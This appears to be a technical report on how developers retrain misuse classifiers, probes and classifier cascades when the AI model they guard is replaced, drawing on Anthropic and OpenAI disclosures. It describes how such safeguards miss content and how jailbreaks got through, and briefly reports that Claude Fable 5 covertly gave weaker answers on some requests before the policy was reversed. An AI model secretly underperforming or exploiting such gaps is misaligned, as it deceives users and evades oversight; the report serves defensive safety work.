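Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, keeping the training settings and amount of data fixed. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate rose consistently with size. Larger input classifiers also lost less detection on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, which suggests that a larger classifier could help when users try new attacks on the successor. The results are weaker evidence about the successor's answers, because the experiment changed the attacks and the classifier but not the model being guarded.

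Sharma and colleagues ran two other scaling experiments. In one, classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially with more of the training data. In the other, which used a quarter of the training text, adding more kinds of augmentation generally helped too. More rewordings should help most when the classifier misses familiar content in an unfamiliar format. But more data can stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues trained their activation probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not improve it.

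Results from open guard models give less reason to expect much from size:

- *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 62.4% and the 9-billion version 54.7%. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion.
- *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters whose average F1 came within 1.4 points of the best of several much larger guards.
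- *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guards on many kinds of risk and found that the larger ones were not always better.

Most of these comparisons are between finished products that differ in training data and definitions of harm as well as size, and some of the scores also depend on each guard's threshold. *UniGuard* (2026) isolates the effect of size better by applying one training method to guards of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger guards were only marginally better, and the paper concludes that the structure of the training signal matters more than size for generalising to new formats.

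Detecting chemical weapons content may require more knowledge than detecting the everyday harms in most open benchmarks, which could explain why Sharma and colleagues saw steadier gains. In their tests, larger classifiers also generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry exam questions at equal robustness. A developer can check whether a larger classifier helps in its own case by training one on the existing data and running it on the successor's answers, including those the current classifier missed. If detection at the same false-positive rate hardly improves, there is little point in paying to deploy the larger classifier.

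### Starting from a newer base model

The developer can also fine-tune a newer base model on the old examples. In the earlier baking example, the successor recommends scalding part of the flour. The old base may have learned nothing about that technique, and a larger model of the same age may have learned little more. A base with more recent and better pretraining could have learned what the technique achieves, even though no fine-tuning example mentions it. It would still have to connect this to the constitution's idea of harm, which it learns from the old generator's text.

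A small model from the successor's own generation is a natural base for the new classifier. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, built the external classifier guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Haiku 4.5. A newer base does not necessarily need more compute. Their Haiku 4.5 classifier used about a third as much as the earlier one built from Haiku 3.5, partly because of better software. They did not publish a test isolating how much the newer base improved detection, so its benefit on a successor's text remains a reasonable guess.

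The new base should again come straight from pretraining. With any base, the new classifier's scores will have a different scale, so the old threshold no longer applies. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests, since a classifier can improve overall while becoming much weaker against one type of jailbreak.

A developer with no time for training could prompt a strong existing model to judge exchanges. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, adding labelled examples to the prompt generally improved such a classifier, but even with 32 examples it stopped fewer attacks than smaller fine-tuned classifiers. Each check was also more expensive, and the prompted classifier could not easily judge an answer as it streamed.

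### The running cost of a larger classifier

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their two classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. The average exchange in their sample had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so the output classifier processed only about 3% of the text. Assuming the two classifiers cost the same per token, quadrupling the output classifier's cost would raise the overhead only to about 26%, while quadrupling the cost of both would raise it to about 95%.

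The output classifier has to cope with the successor's writing, but enlarging it may cost more than the estimate suggests, because the estimate assumes that it processes each finished answer in one pass. Checking text while the guarded model writes it is evidently more expensive than token counts suggest. In later work by Cunningham and colleagues, replacing a smaller output model with a Haiku-sized one raised the classifiers' cost by about half.

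### Reading the request and answer together

That 50% increase came from switching to an exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer alongside the request, in batches of tokens as the guarded model produces them. The system stores its earlier computation on the request so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

An exchange classifier helps when the successor's answer is hard to interpret without the request, for example when the answer uses a code that the request defined. The request can also provide evidence when the format of the successor's answer is unfamiliar.

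However, detection might rise for the wrong reason if the classifier largely ignores the answer, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. The developer should therefore run the matched-pair test on the exchange classifier using the successor's answers.

If the missed text is in reasoning, tool calls or the unread middle of a long answer, the developer has to send that text to the classifier. This adds tokens to every check and can cause more false alarms, so the developer has to measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate again.

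### Using a cheap classifier to call an expensive one

Running a large exchange classifier on all traffic wastes compute, because nearly all exchanges are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier that decides whether to block them. Anthropic explains that the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm there only triggers a second check.

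If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two classifiers' costs per exchange and $e$ is the share of traffic that the first passes on, the average cost is

$$
C=c_1+e\,c_2 .
$$

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking $c_2$ as 1, the cascade uses about 0.43, less than half the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

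In a cascade, the second classifier checks only the completions that the first passes on, so it can't catch harmful ones that the first misses. In an invented example, the first stage passes on 99% of the old model's harmful completions and the second flags 95% of those, for an overall detection rate of 94%. If the first stage passes on only 90% of the successor's harmful completions and the second still flags 95% of those, overall detection drops to 85.5%. Even a perfect second classifier could raise it only to 90%. The developer should therefore record each stage's verdicts separately.

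This kind of drop takes relatively little extra computing time to repair. If lowering the first threshold brings the share back to 99% but doubles the traffic passed on, from 10% to 20%, the average computing time rises from 0.43 to 0.53, or by 23%. The system's false-positive rate can't exceed that of the second classifier alone, so the main drawback is the added computing time.

The first stage could also check for a subject instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's first-tier classifier only decides whether content is about biology. A subject is probably easier to recognise than harm in an unfamiliar model's writing, but such a filter also sends harmless content, such as students' biology homework, to the second stage.

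Their production system starts with an activation probe, which takes almost no compute to run and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In tests on stored jailbreaks, a probe and an external classifier together beat a pair of external classifiers that used more compute, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less.

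With a successor, this combination might also catch content that a weaker external classifier fails to interpret, because the refitted probe reads the internal states of the model that wrote the text. Cunningham and colleagues did not test this directly, and they found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

They report the following costs and refusal rates, with computing measured relative to the older pair of input and output classifiers:

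| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier, which Anthropic estimates is roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues measured its 0.05% rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the system scored real traffic alongside the live service. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four systems, though that rate is based on a single discovery.

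Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the improvement looks smaller in the table. The older design, as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, refused 0.073% of production traffic, and 0.05% is about a third lower. Both of the other exchange systems refused less than the final one. The four systems did not all guard the same model or handle the same traffic, so small differences between these rates mean little, but the saving in computing is far too large for those mismatches to explain.

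The developers had calibrated the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but both refused a smaller share in production. A threshold set on public conversations may produce a higher or lower refusal rate among a successor's users.

### Matching repairs to symptoms

The developer can choose among these repairs by looking at which answers the classifier missed and how it scored them. More than one row may apply. After any repair, the developer should rerun the whole test on the successor.

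| Symptom in the test | Repair to try | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless scores have fallen by the same amount | Lower the threshold | Little or no rise in false positives |
| Only harmful scores have fallen, and only slightly | Lower the threshold, with a fallback for flagged requests | More false positives, especially for specialists |
| The classifier catches missed answers once they are rewritten in the old format | Retrain with more kinds of augmentation | A training run |
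| Rewriting does not help, but a larger or newer classifier catches the answers | Deploy that classifier with its own threshold | A training run and perhaps more computing |
| Answers look harmless without the request | Use an exchange classifier | About 50% more computing without a cascade; it may ignore the answer |
| The first stage of a cascade lets harmful answers through | Lower the first threshold | More traffic for the expensive classifier |
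| Harm appears in text the classifier never receives | Send it that text | More tokens, and possibly many false positives |
| Flags come after the user has seen harmful detail | Hold back some text before showing it | A delay for every user |
| Harmful and harmless answers to the same request get the same verdict | None of these | The classifier needs matched training examples |
| Even the strongest available classifier misses a new kind of content | None of these | The training data needs examples of that content |
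| Answers once labelled harmless are now usable | None of these | Experts have to revise the labels |
| Experts judge an answer dangerous, but the constitution permits it | None of these | The developer has to change the rules |

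## Whether new training data from an unchanged constitution is enough

When neither a lower threshold nor a larger classifier restores detection, the developer needs new training data. The quickest way to get it is regeneration: keep the constitution, have a helpful-only version of the successor write fresh examples from it, and retrain the classifier on them. Regeneration restores detection if five things are true:

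1. The constitution names every kind of content that the developer wants to block.
2. The successor can write examples of each kind.
3. Those examples resemble what misusers will get from it.
4. The labels are right.
5. The classifier can learn to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

Keeping the constitution unchanged means that old test sets keep their labels and experts have no new rules to review. It also makes changes in the detection rate easier to explain, because a developer that changes the rules and the guarded model together can't easily tell which one caused them.

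Whether new data is enough depends largely on how many of the successor's harmful completions fall into categories that the constitution names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constitution covers 95% of harmful completions, and that training on new data raises detection of these from 85% to 98% but leaves it at 40% for the rest. Overall detection rises from about 83% to 95%. But someone who misuses the model only in the uncovered categories still faces a detection rate of 40%, and more data from the same rules might never change that.

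### What fresh examples fix

Regeneration handles changes in phrasing, format and detail well, because the successor writes the new examples. If the old generator wrote bread recipes as numbered steps and the successor usually uses tables or code, the new training set will contain tables and code. Regeneration can also add content that no rule mentions. If the constitution forbids working bread recipes and the successor includes scalded flour in some of them, the training set will contain correctly labeled examples of that technique.

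The developer has to regenerate the harmless examples as well. If the successor writes the harmful examples but the harmless ones still come from the old model, the classifier can separate the two by which model wrote them. It would then do well in training but flag the successor's harmless answers because of their style.

### Harms that the constitution leaves out

People write a constitution with certain dangers in mind, and those dangers depend partly on what current models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it focused the new deployment measures narrowly on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's older biology safeguards aimed mostly to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons, because evaluations had shown that models such as Opus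 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

Claude Fable 5 can help with much more, and Anthropic restricts a wide range of dual-use biology on it (research that could serve good or harmful ends). If Anthropic had asked Fable 5 for new examples under rules with the older aim, it would have received more expert writing about known weapons but little about the other research it now wants to restrict.

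Two of the report's cases fell into this gap. One researcher used Claude to catalogue venom molecules and build software for optimising them, and another used it to redesign toxins by computer. Both presented their work as largely therapeutic. Anthropic's classifier let nearly all of it through "by design", because it was meant to keep known weapons away from novices and these compounds were new. A classifier trained on fresh data from the same rules should also let the work through, because those rules allow it.

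One option is to write the constitution broadly from the start, because a rule that covers a whole field goes out of date slowly. Fable 5, for example, launched with almost all biology blocked. But such a broad rule also blocks students, doctors and patients, and it gives the generator very little direction. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open input classifier built on Anthropic's method, a coarse instruction tends to produce only a few typical examples. The training data would then be labelled correctly but would leave out much of the field.

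Classifiers generalise to some extent, so one trained on known weapons may flag something similar that no rule names. But the constitution's list of permitted content can limit this. Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons classifiers on examples that labelled hacking and counterfeiting as harmless for the classifiers' purposes. If a developer later wants such a classifier to block a successor's help with hacking, new examples generated from the old constitution will still label hacking as harmless.

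### A rule that becomes ambiguous

A constitution can also cover the right subject but separate allowed from forbidden answers at the wrong level of detail. Suppose the baking constitution forbids "a complete recipe for sourdough" and permits "general information about fermentation". The old model's answers are easy to sort because they either list ingredients and steps or explain that yeast produces gas.

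A user describes a flat, sour loaf to the successor and asks what went wrong. The successor replies that the dough rose for too long, and that letting it rise for two hours less in a cooler kitchen would fix it. This answer is not a complete recipe, but it is hardly general information either, and this user needs it more than another recipe.

Suppose the successor writes 1,000 answers like this for the training set, 600 to prompts for forbidden content and 400 to prompts for permitted content, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. The score that minimises the classifier's training loss on such text is the harmful share, 0.6, by the same calculation as for the opening words of an answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier will miss all the harmful answers. Training on 100,000 examples in the same proportions would only bring the score closer to 0.6.

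The developer has to rewrite the rule. It could forbid "advice that would turn a failed sourdough loaf into a good one, including a correction to a single step", and permit "explanations of fermentation without times, temperatures or quantities". All 1,000 answers then count as harmful, and their scores can approach 1. The drawback is that a food-science student who asks how temperature affects rising dough will now get the fallback.

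### The Fable 5 biology update

Anthropic had to redraw lines of this kind for Fable 5. In biology, good and harmful work often start with the same steps. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data from the revised rules, then retrained and retested the classifier. In Anthropic's tests across its products, biology fallbacks, which send requests to the less capable Claude Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

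This update is the best public example of a developer deciding that it needed new rules as well as new data. New data alone would probably have failed, because the launch rules blocked most biology and the new examples would have carried the same labels. But the update provides little evidence about whether an old constitution can protect a successor, because the guarded model was Fable 5 both before and after, and Anthropic's aim was to reduce false positives.

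The company also didn't publish a detection rate. It reports only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The detection rate can't be worked out from the 85% figure, which counts all fallbacks, whether or not the requests were harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier produced 10,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for harmful requests, and that the new one produces 1,500 on the same traffic.

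| | Fallbacks on harmful requests | Fallbacks on harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| New classifier, if detection is unchanged | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| New classifier, if it misses 40 more | 60 | 1,440 | 1,500 |

The total falls by 85% in both cases. Anthropic may well have kept detection high, since it still blocks dual-use research and a margin of probably harmless requests around it, but the public figures aren't enough to confirm this.

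### How the permitted list affects detection

The Fable 5 rewrite mostly changed what users may ask, but an ablation experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that such changes can also affect how well classifiers catch harm. They trained their chemical-weapons classifiers with and without the synthetic examples from the permitted list, keeping the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text in both cases. Including the examples improved robustness by over 40%, as mentioned earlier.

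Harmless training examples can improve detection because the developer sets the threshold to meet a limit on false positives. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives them higher scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold, and more harmful text scores below it. In the earlier invented example of thresholds, the classifier detected 82% of the old model's harmful text. If harmless scores rose by one point, keeping false positives at 0.1% would require raising the threshold by one point, and detection would drop to 46%.

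Sharma and colleagues also divided the permitted list into harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text outside chemistry, and retrained the classifiers without each group in turn. Performance fell every time, especially for the output classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers, so a developer can't safely update only the part of the list closest to the prohibited content.

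A permitted list written for the old model may leave out advanced questions that people only start asking once a successor can answer them. Regenerating the training data produces new answers on the topics already listed, but it doesn't add topics. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives by finding topics that the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the constitution's permitted list and retraining. They also recommend updating the constitution regularly as tests reveal weaknesses.

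More harmless examples do not always help, though. Sharma and colleagues trained their chemical-weapons classifiers without the data from automated attacks because its "benign" questions were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels noisy.

### Narrow variety in generated examples

The constitution may name a category that the successor then covers thinly. A model has no memory of what it wrote in earlier batches, so it keeps returning to its likeliest outputs, as *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out. Suppose a successor mentions a certain technique once in every 100,000 answers on a subject. The chance that a set of 100,000 answers leaves it out altogether is

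$$
(1-10^{-5})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.37 .
$$

If the constitution names a technique, the developer can ask for a thousand examples of it. Otherwise the training set will probably contain one or two, too few to teach the classifier much.

*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) measured this narrowness in ordinary text by comparing samples of 10,000 examples from a real dataset, a model-rewritten version of it, and a set of purely synthetic chats. Pairs of synthetic chats shared about three times as many two-word sequences as pairs from either of the other sets. The synthetic chats also formed dense clusters, while the rewritten text stayed about as varied as the original.

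The usual concern about synthetic data is model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's text and rare content gradually disappears. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loop and recommends anchoring the data in human writing. Regenerating the classifier's training data doesn't create the full loop, because the classifier learns from the successor's text but doesn't write the next training set. Repetition and missing rare cases are still concerns. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that synthetic data is most useful for rare, difficult and safety-relevant situations, which models produce least often by default.

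A developer might respond by pushing the generator towards more extreme examples. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested a form of this in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal states to make its text show more of some trait. The researchers steered models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers unfaithful to a source document. They then replaced the bad examples in a detector's training data with the steered ones and tested the detector on the original test sets.

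Stronger steering made the answers less varied in seven of eight model-trait combinations. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, detectors tended to be worse when their training examples showed the trait more strongly, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.57. The best steered data beat ordinary prompting on three of the four traits, but only 29 of the 112 settings in the main experiment beat it. Deshpande and colleagues found that a score combining trait strength, coherence and variety predicted a detector's performance more consistently than strength and coherence alone.

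A larger model is also not always a better generator of training data. The version with 7 billion parameters did better than the one with 32 billion on the combined score in 14 of 16 comparisons. This is evidence against assuming that a successor will write a better training set just because it knows more, but only weak evidence, because the experiment covered one model family, used no weapons-related content, and trained detectors only on the smaller model's text.

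Developers can force more variety into the training data, as HaloGuard 1.0 shows. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, and the generator has to write examples for every subcategory. Within each one, it varies the type of interaction, the depth of information and the format. It also imitates the length and tone of real prompts, because generated requests otherwise look too clean and the classifier learns to recognise that. Of the roughly 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful and 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden category. The smaller version of the classifier reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks. That score reflects the whole method, so we can't tell from it how much the fine subcategories contributed.

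This method still relies on lists written by hand, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* notes that such scenarios can only be as varied as the designer anticipates. The successor may not supply the missing ideas. A generator prompted with known jailbreaks may combine them in new ways but still miss a trick that a determined attacker finds after weeks of work. Human red-teamers remain the main source of such examples.

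### Misuse that looks like ordinary science

A generator prompted to write a harmful request will often write one that sounds harmful, but real misusers have good reason to avoid sounding harmful. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said people do not announce a plan to build a weapon, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

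All five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report looked like science, and the people involved were working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries and does not assert that they intended harm. Besides the work on venoms and toxins, which the rules allowed, the cases were:

- In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous.
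- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest class of models, which the company estimates gave mostly clerical help.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the proposal focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone do the opposite.

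The two blocked projects suggest that rules written for known dangers can catch polite, professional requests. The unblocked cases pose a problem beyond style. If a proposal to weaken a virus and a plan to strengthen one need the same paragraph, a classifier can't learn from examples of that paragraph which project it belongs to.

Some of the evidence was also outside the text. The first case worried Anthropic partly because the work would take place at a military research institute, and users in several cases had disguised their location. In the project on redesigned toxins, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxin's identity vague in progress reports. But institutional ties alone are a poor guide. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company concludes that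 classifiers can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harms in such areas, and that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users.

Developers can reply that they will add real cases to the training data. Anthropic says it has incorporated its findings from all five into its safeguards, but it doesn't say whether this meant new rules, new training examples or new checks on accounts. In cybersecurity, Anthropic similarly analysed 832 accounts it had banned over a year, then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its probes to more kinds of risky behaviour.

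Adding a real case to the training data helps only if its label agrees with the constitution. If the developer adds the Opus 5 grant application as a harmful example but the constitution still permits research on weakening viruses, the generator will keep producing similar text labelled harmless, and a handful of real examples will make little difference. The developer first has to decide what made the case dangerous and write that into the constitution. Even then, the training data will contain only the kinds of misuse that someone has noticed.

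### One model family in every role

Anthropic's method labels each of the generator's answers by its instruction, so an answer counts as harmful if the prompt asked for a harmful one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses a strict version of this approach to train a system for sorting legal communications. Code first writes a specification for each document and derives every label from it by fixed rules. A model then writes the text, so no model has to infer the labels afterwards.

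The generated text may still not match its label. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples will apply its own standard of safety instead of the developer's policy. A successor might write a vague answer where the policy needed an expert one, or a confident answer that doesn't work. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) argues that the assumptions about truth behind synthetic data matter at least as much as the data's connection to real records. Here the assumption is that the generator can identify a harmful answer to each question.

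Someone therefore has to check the labels, and the most convenient checker is often another copy of the same model. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a pipeline in which Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored all the text. The pipeline wasn't meant for training a misuse classifier, but a misuse team could easily make the same choice. *GLiGuard* used GPT-4.1 to label the kinds of harm and jailbreak in existing unsafe examples. It describes those tasks as weakly supervised, and none of its main benchmarks depends on those labels.

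A model may fail to detect mistakes that it would make itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the generator's labels are wrong. A checker with different weaknesses that catches 80% of the errors leaves 1% of labels wrong, while a checker from the generator's own model family that catches only 30% leaves 3.5% wrong. If a model from that family also grades the final test, its grades will count the shared mistakes as correct when the classifier repeats them, so the measured detection rate will be higher than the true one.

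Generating the training data with several model families should help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on text from more varied sources can reduce the narrowing of its output. It also suggests a possible link between that narrowing and self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own kind of text when it acts as a judge. The study concerned models that write text, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers. A legal obstacle is that many developers forbid using their models' outputs to train other models.

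Human checkers can have the same problem if they work only from the constitution. HaloGuard 1.0 reports a review of the harmful prompts that its classifier had apparently missed, and concludes that the benchmarks had mislabelled most of them. That may be right, because public benchmarks contain many such errors. But reviewers who judge harm only by the constitution will count any harm it omits as a labelling error.

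Outside reviewers can correct technical mistakes and point out missing categories, but they can't settle how much useful biology the public should give up for a given reduction in risk. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies make such judgements without democratic oversight (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

### Answers that make no sense without the request

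Sometimes the rules and labels are right but the classifier doesn't receive enough information to apply them. "Leave it in for another 40 minutes" could be the last line of a bread recipe or a pottery lesson. An output classifier that reads only this sentence has to give it the same score in both cases, whichever model wrote the training data.

Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training their input classifier to block requests that set up a code or otherwise make the answer unreadable without the request. That rule concerns how people communicate, so a generator given only a list of forbidden chemistry topics would never produce examples of it. An exchange classifier can handle more of these cases if its training examples include the request.

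### Testing the old rules on new answers

A developer can check whether the constitution still covers the successor's harmful answers before generating new training data. In the earlier invented test comparing two models' answers, the classifier missed 60 of the successor's 1,000 harmful completions. Two experts could independently decide whether the constitution forbids each of the 60 and record why the classifier might have missed it. Suppose they sort the answers as follows.

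| What the experts find | Missed answers | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The rules clearly forbid the answer, and its phrasing, format or detail is new | 41 | Regenerate the data from the same rules |
| The experts disagree about what the rules say | 9 | Rewrite the rule, then regenerate |
| The rules permit the answer, but both experts consider it dangerous | 6 | Add a category, then regenerate |
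| The answer makes no sense without the request | 4 | Use an exchange classifier |

If regenerating the training data fixed all 41 answers in the top row, detection would rise from 94% to 98.1%. That might be enough for a release, but not if the six dangerous answers that the rules permit were the ones that mattered most to a weapons programme, so the experts should also rate severity. They should also read some answers that the classifier flagged and some that the graders called harmless, because an outdated constitution can hide problems in both groups.

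A developer with more time can test this directly by having the successor write two training sets of equal size, one from the old constitution and one from a revised version, and training the same base model on each. The developer would then set both classifiers' thresholds to the same false-positive rate and run them on answers that experts had labelled without consulting either constitution. No known public study has done this for a successor. Anthropic's August update allowed a similar comparison on a single model, because the company had two constitutions for Fable 5, but it published only the drop in fallbacks.

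## When classifiers are retrained, and how often

A developer may need to retrain a classifier because the model it guards has changed, a newer base model for the classifier is available, someone has reported a bypass, the classifier produces too many false positives, or the policy has changed. If only the guarded model has changed, the old classifier may still work. Each reason calls for different training data and different checks afterwards, so the developer should identify the reason before starting a training run.

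### What prompts retraining

When a classifier will guard a new model, developers should run the paired test described earlier and retrain the classifier if it misses too many of the successor's harmful completions. In public, developers instead say they update their safeguards because the new model can do more. Anthropic describes the classifiers it launched with Claude Fable 5 as extending its earlier ones to cover more. It broadened their biology coverage because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first released a model that it treated as highly capable in that field.

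It can be worth rebuilding a classifier on a newer base model just to save computing. Cunningham and colleagues first guarded Claude Opus 4 with an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 3.5, then with a cascade whose larger classifier they built from Haiku 4.5. The guarded model stayed the same, so they didn't need to replace the training text to match new outputs.

To retrain a classifier after a reported bypass, the developer needs examples of the new technique, variations on it, and harmless text that resembles it. It also has to decide how urgent the retraining is. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. IT Brief New Zealand reports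 that the proposed levels run from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A bypass that only gives people what weaker models already offer could probably wait for the next planned training run, but a universal jailbreak could not.

False positives can also justify retraining, as with the biology classifier that Anthropic updated in August 2026. The main risk of retraining for this reason is that the new classifier misses more harmful text, so the developer has to repeat the detection test even though nobody has complained about missed harm.

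A change in policy doesn't always require retraining. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, without telling the user, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company reversed the policy about a day after launch, when researchers objected. Anthropic then revised the model's system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead. A developer can make that kind of change in the software that acts on the classifier's flags, without changing the classifier's weights.

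Changing what counts as forbidden is different because it makes the labels on some of the old training examples wrong. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. A classifier trained under the older rule would keep blocking that work until the developer relabelled the examples and retrained it, or exempted the work in some other way.

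### The disclosed record

The table lists changes that developers have announced since December 2025. Some are changes to safeguards that may not have involved retraining, and the last column lists what each account leaves out.

| Date | Account and guarded model | Change | Reason | Undisclosed in the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probe fitted to this model, plus a text classifier built from Haiku 4.5 | New guarded model, lower cost | How detection compares with the same classifier on an older model |
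| 2026, at the launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Activation classifiers added, and better coverage of universal jailbreaks | New guarded model, jailbreaks found by automated attacks | Detection rates |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | New classifiers with wider coverage | New guarded model with greater abilities | Whether the earlier classifiers would have missed more |
| 10 June 2026 | Goldman, Claude Fable 5 | Limits on AI-development requests made visible | Policy | Whether any classifier changed |
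| 30 June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Improved cybersecurity classifier | Reported bypass | Number of tests, false-positive rate |
| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Biology classifier retrained | False positives | Detection rate |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Monitoring with more context for high-risk users, and old jailbreaks retested | New guarded model with greater abilities | Whether any classifier was retrained on Astra's text, detection rates |

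None of these accounts cites a measured drop in detection on a new model's text as the reason for a change. Developers may measure such drops privately. But whenever the guarded model changed, the developer also changed the safeguards, so the record can't show whether the old classifiers would have worked on the new model.

The record also shows only roughly how often developers retrain. Anthropic announced three rounds of classifier work for Fable 5 in 59 days, but the June repair concerned cybersecurity and the August one biology, so each of those two classifiers may have gone through only one round after launch. Fable 5 also came with the narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic says have accompanied all its recent frontier models. Anthropic may have carried the same classifiers from model to model or trained new ones each time.

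### Fable 5's suspension and return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of cyber defenders the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. In cybersecurity, an activation probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier.

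Anthropic trained these classifiers on a collection of forbidden cybersecurity exchanges. It altered the exchanges to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, then repeatedly added attacks written by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts over many turns, because those make widespread abuse possible. Anthropic does not say in its description of this process which model wrote the answers in the original exchanges, so outsiders can't tell how closely the training text matched Fable 5's writing.

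The classifiers were tested on the new model before release. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on known software vulnerabilities, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. This is one of the few published detection figures for a classifier guarding a much more capable new model. The test didn't include efforts to evade the safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't report the same classifiers' rate on an older model's attempts. The 410 attempts also covered only 41 vulnerabilities, so they provide less information than 410 independent tests would. The classifiers flagged attempts after an average of 27 turns, in runs of up to 300.

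Anthropic reported that outside attackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a bug-bounty programme, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The classifiers and the fallback triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

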